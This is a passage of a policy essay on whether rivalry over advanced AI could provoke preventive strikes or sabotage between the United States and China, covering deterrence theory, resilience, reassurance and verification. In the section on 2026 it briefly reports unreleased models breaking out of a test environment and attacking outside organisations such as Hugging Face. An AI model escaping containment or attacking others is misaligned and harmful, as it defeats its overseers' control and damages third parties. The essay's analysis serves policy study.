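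However, disabling a building is easier than disabling a company. Banks, payment firms and a ride-sharing service in the Gulf had disruptions, but AP found that the effects were local, and Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions. A frontier training project might be harder to move, since it can need a large share of a developer's best chips in one place. But an outage of six months or so is much shorter than the roughly three-year delay needed to make a strike worthwhile in the earlier invented example.

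Iran's strikes are weak evidence about whether MAIM would deter anyone. Iran said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there; Amazon declined to comment. Iran was not trying to stop an AI project, and Tom's Hardware reports that it attacked after American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Its attacks therefore don't show how Washington would respond if China attacked a data centre on American soil in peacetime.

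### What governments have done with the idea

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is linked to Hendrycks's organisation, has been urging policymakers to put it into practice. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the AI race, whereas a government that accepted MAIM would have to give up hope of winning outright.

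A government could still use parts of MAIM without endorsing it. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and military cyber units already prepare to disrupt it, as part of their job. Chinese and American officials may therefore already have plans to sabotage each other's AI projects. But plans don't deter a rival that doesn't know about them, and neither government has told the other which kinds of AI research would lead it to act.

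## The case that preventive attack is unlikely

James Fearon's bargaining theory explains why a state might attack a rival before the rival grows stronger, but he doubts that AGI would give the United States or China a good reason to do so. In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons would still protect a state that had fallen behind in AI. That state could destroy some of an invader's cities, so it would not have to strike first to survive.

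Fearon uses "AGI" loosely, for anything from today's language models to superintelligence. He accepts that AGI would greatly change armies and economies. But its owner could escape nuclear deterrence only by destroying a rival's nuclear forces in one surprise attack or by stopping almost every weapon fired in return. He thinks AGI would not make either of these reliable.

### Why a disarming strike would be so hard

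The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. That would take thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles and people, and no one could rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy. AGI might produce better simulations, but they would rest on assumptions nobody could check. Fearon therefore can't see how AGI could give a leader a reliable estimate of the chance of success.

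Suppose an attack has 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9% of the time. The chance that they all work is only 37%. To raise it to 99%, each step could fail no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. A real attacker would send spare missiles, so one failure would not necessarily ruin the attack. But it would be disastrous if even a small share of the target's warheads survived. China had roughly 600 warheads in 2025, and an attack that destroyed 99% of them would leave about six.

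The defender can also make the problem harder by building decoys, keeping bombers in the air, or having a general choose between plans by tossing a coin in private. A superintelligence could not predict the toss without information it has no way of getting. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. Fearon also draws on the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, in which Edward Geist argues that combining data from many sensors to locate an entire nuclear force may be impossible for any computer.

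A cyberattack might avoid some of these difficulties by disabling the rival's command system or the weapons themselves. Fearon replies that the rival could repair a command system, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the repair was complete. States can also air-gap their nuclear systems, disconnecting them from outside networks, and protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. These measures are sensible but don't guarantee security, since Stuxnet reached an Iranian enrichment plant that had no connection to the internet.

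### Why a perfect defence would be harder still

A near-perfect missile defence would have to cope with large numbers of missiles that change course unpredictably and fly among decoys. Even if AGI solved that problem, a rival could still deliver nuclear weapons by releasing underwater drones near a port or smuggling small bombs into the country. Fearon points out that smugglers bring in huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them.

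Russia's concern about American missile defences, for example, already seems to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel long distances by itself. Such weapons preserve deterrence but create new dangers, and Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore secure forces would be costly and risky.

He makes an exception for an AGI that could brainwash a country's generals or leaders. He has no answer to that, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among anyone's five biggest problems. He also objects to treating AGI as capable of anything physics allows, because no policy could protect against every danger people might then imagine. Zweibelson (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, predicting an "immediate and total disruption to strategic thought" within a decade or less. If Zweibelson is right, old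 theories of deterrence may be a poor guide, but his prediction is too general to give a government any particular reason to think an attack would help.

### Strength and the willingness to take risks

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, won by size, strength and skill, and an intense crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side that cares more about the dispute can outbid a stronger opponent.

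North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has a far larger arsenal but has not forced North Korea to give up its weapons. Fearon concludes that rapid economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival either.

Suppose, for illustration, that winning a dispute is worth 10 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker one, that backing down is worth nothing, and that nuclear war would be a loss of 100 for either. The stronger state will accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 9% to win, and the weaker one up to about 23%. Better tanks and drones don't affect these limits. AI would lead the stronger state to accept a higher risk than its rival only if it cut the stronger state's losses in a nuclear war by more than two thirds.

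But the same logic can help an attacker. If China believed that an American AI project threatened its survival, while the United States thought it was risking only that project, China might be willing to take more risk than the United States. Fearon's argument that preventive attack is unlikely therefore depends on his claim that a rival's AGI would not threaten a nuclear state's survival, and on leaders believing this.

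His argument also doesn't cover every possible war. He thinks AI could help a state take marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, since attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. Widespread hacking might discourage war slightly, because a government that suspects hidden flaws in its own systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation.

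### When attack would become likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask what would make a government want to use force to stop a rival's AI programme or to protect its own lead, which is a broader question than Fearon's. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and consider its political effects assuming that rapid progress continues.

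Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables. The last column below applies these variables to the present situation and is not Burdette and Demelash's own scoring.

| Variable | Attack is likelier if leaders expect | The United States and China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The shift in power | A large and rapid shift that leaves them at a rival's mercy | AI research is faster at one developer at least, but nobody has shown a comparable military gain |
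| How well an attack would work | Force to stop or delay the rival's rise | Data centres are exposed, but researchers and copies of models could survive |
| What an attack would cost | A conflict that stays limited | Both states could retaliate with nuclear weapons |
| Whether conflict is inevitable | War anyway, or extreme demands from a stronger rival | They are serious rivals, especially over Taiwan, but their leaders have agreed to talks on AI |

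Burdette and Demelash think the danger of preventive attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect it to arrive quickly and give its first owner a lasting lead. Leaders would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders who believed all of this about an enemy committed to destroying them might gamble on war.

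These conditions are hard to meet, and some of them conflict. A government that thinks a rival's AI threatens its survival has a strong reason to attack, but the rival may value the project just as highly and retaliate accordingly. A small attack is less likely to start a war but also less likely to stop the project. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. Burdette reached a similar judgement with Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak in a July 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't".

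Surprisingly, a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, according to *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the study. This is plausible, because a state that already has AGI knows the technology works and may feel better able to limit retaliation. A state that is behind would have to attack an opponent it expects to become stronger, over a technology it may never have seen.

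If the American government learned that one of its developers had secretly built AGI, it might be tempted to sabotage Chinese laboratories before they caught up, even if Beijing had detected nothing. Letting China see the American lead might reassure Beijing about some things, but it would not remove Washington's temptation to protect that lead.

The whole framework depends on what leaders believe about AI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that teaching politicians how powerful AI may become could make preventive attack more likely, but that keeping them ignorant seems irresponsible.

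A state that is behind may also gain more by copying its rival's research than by attacking. Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy what they learn, and then try to put the technology to better use. Destroying the American laboratories would destroy the research China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

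### What happened to nuclear programmes

States have faced a similar decision about rivals' nuclear programmes, and have usually chosen not to attack. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and none had its nuclear sites attacked by another state's military before it succeeded. This count excludes programmes that attacks may have helped to stop, such as Iraq's and Syria's, so it understates how often states attacked and how effective those attacks were.

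In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied when states attacked nuclear programmes, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. They found that a state was more likely to do either if it had fought the country building the bomb, if that country was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. By these measures, China's AI programme looks like a possible American target. The two countries fought each other in Korea, China is an autocracy, and their interests often conflict.

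But states that seriously considered a preventive attack often did not carry one out. American officials studied ways to stop China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, and explored working with the Soviet Union. In September 1964 they decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China tested its first bomb the following month. In 1969, after border clashes with China, Soviet officials asked how Washington would react if they attacked Chinese nuclear sites. They did not attack either, although China's arsenal was still tiny.

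The United States also considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 but negotiated instead. Even without using nuclear weapons, North Korea could have done terrible damage to Seoul, which is close to the border. In other cases, such as those of Britain and France, the United States had no reason to bomb because it had little to fear from their nuclear weapons.

Attacks have been more common when the target could do little to retaliate. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. In June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States then bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar in response, but it had no nuclear weapons.

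The strikes on Iran also show how uncertain the benefits of an attack can be. American intelligence analysts estimated early on that the strikes had delayed the nuclear programme by months, but the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. International inspectors could not confirm what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. The renewed bombing in 2026 suggests that Israel and the United States did not think the first strikes had been enough.

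Nuclear history is only a partial guide to AI. The most important difference is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes attack less likely than against the states Fuhrmann and Kreps studied, which did not yet have them. The Soviet decision not to attack China in 1969 is a closer comparison than the bombing of Iraq or Iran.

Other differences have the opposite effect or make the outcome harder to predict. A nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium, which a state can't copy the way it can copy an AI model. A nuclear test also shows that the programme has succeeded, and an AI programme has no equivalent event. States learned to live with rivals' nuclear weapons because those weapons did not make their own useless. They might be less willing to tolerate a rival's AI if they thought it would make their nuclear weapons useless.

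### The dispute about second-strike forces

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre of RAND warned senators in March that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", and that he was particularly concerned about cyberspace. In a chapter published six months later, Fearon responds to the same warning, which Mitre also made in a paper with Joel Predd. Fearon considers such a weapon too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

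*The Free World Must Prevail*, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. Aschenbrenner also notes that Israel and its allies claimed to have intercepted 99% of some 300 missiles that Iran launched in one attack. These examples support his view that modest technical advantages can decide a conventional war, but they are much weaker evidence about nuclear war. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a defense that intercepted 99% of 300 nuclear missiles would still let three through.

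*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy think tank IAPS, makes a more careful case by examining whether China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. Losing "nearly all its power" could mean that the Communist Party had fallen, or that China was no longer a great power. The paper treats the size of the gap between the two countries as more important than who gets there first. A small lead might grow quickly once one side had automated AI research.

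Fearon's argument doesn't fully answer this concern, because China could stop being a great power without being invaded. But the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons when it lost its status and allies and then collapsed between 1989 and 1991, and it did not attack the United States to prevent this. One case can't show that every declining power would be so restrained. The Soviet decline also had mostly internal causes, whereas Chinese leaders might blame theirs on a particular American laboratory.

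Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, agrees with Fearon and argues that AI's effect on stability will depend fundamentally on whether states keep their second-strike capability. Many studies focus instead on the risk that machines will miscalculate or speed up a war beyond human control. Fearon's argument about a complete disarming strike is stronger than his opponents', because he can name countermeasures that would work against many kinds of AI, while they rely on weapons that nobody has yet described in detail.

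His argument is weaker on timing. A state can disconnect a command system fairly quickly, but building submarines takes years, and if a rival's AI research has accelerated in secret, the state may not know it needs them. The best precaution is to strengthen nuclear forces before there is a specific threat, as Russia did with Poseidon, though this can alarm the other side.

### False fears

A government could attack because it wrongly believes that its rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike. RAND (2018) held workshops with experts in AI and nuclear security on how AI might affect the nuclear balance. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported their conclusion that a system for tracking launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already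 worked, presumably because the threatened state could still use its weapons before losing them.

Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, makes the same point about AGI, that leaders' expectations matter more than how close the technology really is. This weakens Fearon's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. Fearon thinks that even a leader who believed the odds were better would be unlikely to plan a nuclear first strike, because the political gains would rarely seem worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis or the early days of a war, when each side might fear that the other was about to strike.

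RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty about AGI could increase the pressure for preventive action, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The effect probably depends on how serious the consequences of acting would be. A leader may want near-certainty before launching missiles but authorise a cyber operation on much weaker evidence.

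There is little evidence about how leaders would behave. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticizes researchers for using only literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames to explore claims that AI undermines deterrence. Fearon's more reassuring claims also rest on reasoning, since nobody can test a disarming strike or a leader's reaction to superintelligence.

### Sabotage short of war

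The sceptics' case is much weaker when applied to covert sabotage. War could be as unlikely as Burdette and Demelash estimate even if states often tried to corrupt training runs, recruit insiders or damage power supplies. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy, and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme came years before Israel and the United States bombed the country.

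Mueller points out that making an attack less likely to succeed deters it only if the attacker would also lose a lot by trying. Some attacks on AI would involve very small losses, so a government might try one even with a tiny chance of success. In the earlier example of a limited strike, the chance of acceleration multiplied by the chance of success had to exceed about 22% for the strike to be worthwhile. If the attacker would lose 0.1 from a cyber operation rather than 1, that threshold falls to about 2.2%. An operation with a 20% chance of success then becomes worthwhile once the government thinks there is about an 11% chance that its rival is accelerating.

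The possibility of escalation can reverse this result. If the cyber operation has a 2% chance of starting a war that costs 50, its expected cost rises by 1 and the threshold rises to about 24%. Nuclear weapons can therefore discourage even low-cost sabotage if the government planning it takes the risk of escalation seriously. A government that expects never to be caught may treat that risk as zero.

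## Resilience and reassurance instead of threats

Nuclear weapons may not deter a cheap cyber operation that a government expects to keep secret. But a state can organise its AI industry so that such an operation would achieve little, and it can give rivals less reason to try one. Supporters of this approach want their country to be able to survive a surprise, whoever is ahead in AI. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and recommends it as the central goal of AI policy.

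Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues points out that an AI race causes a war only if it gives leaders a reason to use force and they then decide that force is worth the risk. Much of the debate is about the reason, but Mueller concentrates on the decision and describes three ways to influence it.

### Mueller's three approaches

He calls the first approach "protect and preempt". A state can make an attack look unlikely to succeed by shooting down missiles, hiding or hardening its facilities, or keeping spares, perhaps in allied countries. Hardening means concrete for a data centre, better code for a model and personal security for a researcher. All this takes money and slows research, even if nobody ever attacks. The main weakness is that the attacker chooses the target. An AI industry depends on chip factories, power stations, data centres and people, so protecting most of them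 may only direct the attacker to the rest. The "preempt" part involves destroying a rival's means of attack before it can use them, which could start a major war between the United States and China.

Under "threaten and respond", a state promises to retaliate. This looks cheaper, because the United States already pays for armed forces that can fight China, but it is hard to make the threat believable. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry in return may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it might welcome damage to both industries. If the threat is to do something worse, the attacker may doubt that the state would really do it. Mueller notes that a state could make escalation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting them far from civilians, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

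Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker would gain 5 from sabotage and lose 20 if punished, and that the victim would punish a known attacker half the time. If the attacker is sure to be identified, it expects to lose 10 from punishment, which is more than it would gain, so it holds back. If its chance of being identified is only 20%, it expects to lose 2 and goes ahead. The threat deters it only if that chance is above 50%. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage, which makes them less tempting.

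The "reassure and reward" approach makes peace more attractive. Without it, desperate leaders may choose a disastrous war, as Mueller says Japan's did in 1941. The United States could offer China joint research or be more open about its aims. Even a project shared only with American allies might reassure Beijing, if Chinese leaders thought the allies would restrain Washington. But shared technology can make a rival better at attacking. The main weakness is that either side can withdraw a reward or break a promise, so Mueller prefers benefits that continue only while both behave well. Reputations also change slowly, and he thinks this approach is more promising for other countries than for China, at least in the near term.

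States will probably combine all three approaches, but a state can't maximize its protection and also stay vulnerable to reassure a rival. Mueller thinks better ways to identify attackers are clearly desirable, because they support retaliation without threatening anyone who hasn't attacked. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. But companies shape expectations about AGI much more than the American government does, and bold predictions help them raise money.

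### AGI Rideout

A country whose nuclear force has second-strike capability can "ride out" an attack, so it has less need to launch missiles at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy applies a similar idea to AI. They want the United States to have an AI industry that can survive an attack, and to be able to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities.

An anonymous blog review of the strategy, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists protective measures including hardening and dispersing infrastructure, keeping spare capacity and protecting staff. Mueller's chapter lists four powers that AGI enthusiasts expect and that the United States might have to counter: irresistible military and cyber attacks, defences that make a state invulnerable, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. Countermeasures could address all of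 these except economic growth.

According to the review, the strategy would create an intelligence centre to watch rivals' AI and one agency to develop countermeasures. The reviewer finds this inconsistent, because Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a government can tell when a rival is close to AGI. But spotting a weapon is a different task from measuring the pace of research. Armed forces have to build a weapon, test it and train people to use it, and spies can find evidence of each step, although this warning comes late.

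Frelinger and Mueller want precautions that will be useful whatever course AI takes and that leave future leaders as many choices as possible. They are not trying to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. Mueller says on RAND's podcast that most of their argument would also apply to other kinds of advanced AI.

The review argues that relying on racing is unwise. Racing works only if the United States gets to AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each of these conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be only about one in three.

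Rideout's cost is unclear. The reviewer quotes a description of it as a "relatively low-cost strategy" but reasonably doubts this, given how much it would involve. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives an idea of the work required. It recommends making AI data centres the 17th sector that the federal government treats as critical infrastructure, with minimum standards for physical and network security. It also recommends more data centres to provide spare capacity, which would require more electricity and faster permits.

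A company could use spare capacity to serve ordinary customers and switch it to research after an attack. Blast walls and guards have no such second use, and Mueller expects companies to resist paying for protection unless convinced they need it.

### Promises not to attack

Mazarr, who is also at RAND, puts more emphasis on reassurance. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, while MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first. In his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, and the two governments could work together on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

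Mazarr does not expect promises to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He also wants the United States to gather better intelligence on Chinese AI and to keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind. The most important element of his proposal is resilience throughout society, including better network security, protected infrastructure and plans for working through disruption. An attacker would then have to expect retaliation even if its first attack succeeded.

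RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a rivalry in which sabotage is each side's best choice in a single encounter. The rivalry becomes even less stable when the model includes repeated encounters, "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes. But shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first decide how closely to supervise their own AI industries, then repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove that it is complying. In the model, checks also become less effective as AGI seems to get closer, because there is less time to punish cheating.

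Suppose a state gains 10 by cheating on an agreement and, once caught, loses 1 for each month until AGI arrives. If cheating is always caught at once, the agreement holds while AGI is more than ten months away. If cheating is caught only half the time, the agreement holds only while AGI is more than twenty months away. Hidden acceleration weakens an agreement because it makes cheating harder to detect and may bring AGI closer.

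### A dispersed, hardened research cluster

Suppose an American developer moves all its AI research from one large site to ten smaller ones. It can continue as long as four survive, so an attacker has to destroy at least seven. The table uses the limited strike from the earlier invented example. Launching that strike means a loss of 1 and is worthwhile only if the chance the attacker assigns to acceleration, multiplied by the chance of success, is above about 22%.

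| Research cluster | Chance of destroying each site attacked | Chance of stopping the research | Strike pays if the believed chance of acceleration is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary site | 80% | 80% | about 28% |
| Ten ordinary sites | 80% | about 88% | about 25% |
| Ten hardened sites | 50% | about 17% | never |
| Ten hardened sites, four of them hidden | 50% | 0% | never |

Dispersal alone makes the developer slightly less safe in this example, because the attacker can miss three sites and still succeed. In practice, the attacker would need more missiles and take a greater risk of escalation, which the table leaves out by keeping the cost at 1. Most of the added safety comes from hardening. Once the sites are hardened, hiding four of them gives no extra protection against this strike, although it makes the programme much harder for a rival to assess.

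A cyberattack could reach all ten sites through a single flaw if they run the same software. If such an attack has a downside of only 0.1 and a 50% chance of success, it is worthwhile for the rival once it thinks the chance of acceleration is above about 4%. The developer would need separate systems and offline backups as well as thicker walls.

The most dangerous time is during construction. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of a secret acceleration at 20% when it notices the new sites. Its analysts think a developer that is accelerating would be twice as likely to build them as one that is only being cautious, so they raise their estimate to 33%. The research is still at the old site, where a strike is worthwhile if that chance exceeds 28%. Beijing now has a reason to attack that it lacked before construction, and it will lose the opportunity once the research moves.

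If Beijing had initially put the chance at 5%, the same discovery would have raised it only to about 10%. It is therefore safer to build protection before a rival becomes suspicious. National standards like those the American Security Project recommends could also help. If every AI data centre had to meet them, a rival would learn little from seeing one developer fortify its site.

The developer could also harden its sites without hiding them. Rivals could still use satellites to count the sites and estimate their electricity use. Mueller argues that most protective measures add little to a state's power to attack, which should make them less alarming than new missiles. But a rival that fears American dominance may worry less about the protection itself than about losing its last way to stop the project. The review of Rideout similarly warns that Beijing could see hardening as preparation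 for a technological monopoly.

Mazarr's proposal has the same problem. He recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry, but he also wants to know as much as possible about China's. If Beijing took the same advice, Washington would find it harder to learn how fast Chinese research was moving, and reassurance would depend more on the promises of restraint he proposes.

### If one side pulls far ahead

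The main objection is that protecting a laboratory doesn't help much if a rival's AI becomes overwhelmingly better. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that nuclear deterrence survived because weapons improved slowly enough for each side to adapt. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been tempted to strike before Soviet forces became harder to destroy. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* agrees with Fearon that a disarming strike is nearly impossible now, but warns that a gap in AI capabilities could change this.

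Mazarr answers that superintelligence will come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will give one side complete control. He expects many advantages to take years to have practical effects, because people will still have to test discoveries and manufacture products. Mueller assumes that AGI will not arrive before the 2030s and will then take more than a few years to spread widely through economies and armed forces. If they are right, a state that falls behind will have time to respond, and by Fearon's argument its nuclear weapons should protect it in the meantime.

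Being first may also be worth less than it seems. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country that adopts advanced AI later could overtake the leader by losing less to accidents and misuse. Suppose advanced AI brings each country 10 units of benefit a year. The leader starts two years early but loses 4 units a year this way, while the follower loses only 2. The follower catches up in total net benefit six years after it starts. This is a good argument against racing carelessly, but it depends on the leader not using its two-year lead to disable the follower.

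Mazarr accepts that his conclusion could change if a single clear threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence. Even without one, hidden acceleration can make a company's gradual progress look sudden to a rival. The rival might then have to respond to several years of small steps at once.

Whether a state can respond to a rival's new weapon in time depends on how quickly it can develop countermeasures. Suppose the weapon takes 24 months to develop, the other side discovers it after eight, and a countermeasure takes 15. The countermeasure is then ready a month before the weapon. If AI halves the weapon's development time and the other side discovers it after four months, only eight months remain to respond, and the same countermeasure arrives seven months late. The defender can keep up if its own AI also halves the time it needs, which is why Mazarr combines resilience with continued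 investment in AI.

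## The case for letting rivals see progress

One reason to let rivals see each other's progress is that a state can prepare for a rival's new weapon only if it finds out in time. Sarah Kreps goes furthest, arguing that a faster route to AGI would be safer if rivals could track it, because they would spend less time guessing at each other's progress. In "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, she points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union, including over Berlin and Cuba.

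Kreps assumes "a moderate level of transparency", in which rivals can follow signs of progress such as test scores but designs and training data stay secret. Writing in 2025, she also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, though systems with some of its properties might arrive sooner. She expects AGI to help prevent wars by forecasting, for example, how a rival would react to a blockade. Two governments with similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other, although she accepts that leaders might trust the forecasts too much.

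She also sees why a government might refuse to take part. A state that opens up while its rival stays closed could end up worse off, and China might expect secrecy to give it an early advantage. She therefore proposes proceeding in small steps that the other side can check.

In the same collection, Brundage argues instead that speed leads companies to cut corners. By 2025, AI companies were reporting that outsiders had tested new models for a few days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He also predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. That would leave very little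 time to build the transparency Kreps relies on.

### What 2026 did to the argument

Kreps's timetable now looks too slow. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, eight years before her window starts. Automating AI research would probably bring AGI closer, though it is not the same as reaching AGI as she defines it. Brundage's date may be too early, since Anthropic rated none of its research as fully autonomous in August 2026.

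Faster AI research shortens the wait, but this reduces uncertainty and helps Kreps's case only if disclosure gets faster too. Research has sped up without becoming much easier to see. Faster progress also makes any delay in reporting more serious. If the pace doubles, a rival that learns about new models six months late misses what would previously have been a year of progress.

An incident in July gives some support to Brundage. Unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. IFP warns that faster automated research could leave companies' safeguards further behind, and that competition could make this worse. The July incident shows that moving quickly has dangers that openness between governments would not remove, though it doesn't show that competition caused the failure.

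### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Later that month, AI company employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI progress. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 people, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the letter, Pacing the Frontier, at its launch. More than 1,300 eventually signed. The signatories wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

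The commentator thezvi strongly endorses this request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that it concerns preparation, not a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. The US government can already affect when models are released. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. But a company can keep using a model in its own research while it is unavailable to customers.

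IFP proposes a more specific kind of pacing. The government would decide in advance which automated research is too dangerous, and companies that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. This could only work between rivals if each could see what the other's chips were being used for. IFP warns that without better ways to check, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing, presumably because it is much easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than that it is doing only permitted research.

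### When checking helps

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to companies, while the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon apply it to countries. In the RAND model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x of being first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because the resulting AGI is less safe.

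Accelerating alone therefore gains a country

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

and costs it c. If g is larger than c, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a country that could see its rival holding back would accelerate anyway. If c is larger, neither wants to be the first to accelerate. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, because it will bear the cost in any case. Here checks can help, by giving each side grounds to believe that the other is holding back.

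The model's payoffs also imply how confident a country has to be. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival is also holding back is above g/c. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so g is 12:

| Shared cost of acceleration (c) | Confidence needed that the rival is holding back |
|---|---|
| 10 | No level is enough |
| 15 | 80% |
| 30 | 40% |

If both governments feared a carelessly built AGI, imperfect checks could be good enough, but without that shared fear even perfect checks would achieve nothing.

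Abraham, Kavner and Moon also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In that version, as in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, restraint depends on detecting cheating and is harder to sustain when AGI is likely to arrive soon. The researchers assume that both countries have the same information and see the risks in the same way, so their model does not include hidden acceleration. They base their support for verification on the logic of the game and leave private information to future work.

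### What each measure could show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two tasks. A state has to confirm that its rival is using its declared computing power as it says, and that the rival has no large undeclared supply. The measures below mostly address the first task. Finding hidden data centres depends heavily on intelligence agencies.

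| Measure | What it could show about acceleration | State in late 2026 | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips and data centres | How much computing power research could use | Outsiders make rough estimates | A rival, in part, from chip sales and satellite images |
| Shared test results | How quickly models are improving | Common for released models, patchy for internal ones | Anyone with access to the model |
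| Reports on research automation | How much work AI does, and how much faster research goes | Voluntary, with no standard method | Auditors who can see internal records |
| Notice of large training runs | When a stronger model might appear | No regular American reporting rule | A rival, if the run is large enough to notice |
| Embedded evaluators | The pace of work inside a company | METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic | Evaluators whom both states trust |
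| Inspections | Whether sites match their declarations | Feasible with existing technology | Joint teams, or inspectors from a third country |
| Hardware-based checks | What the chips are doing | Mostly proposals and early research | Either state, if it trusts the devices |

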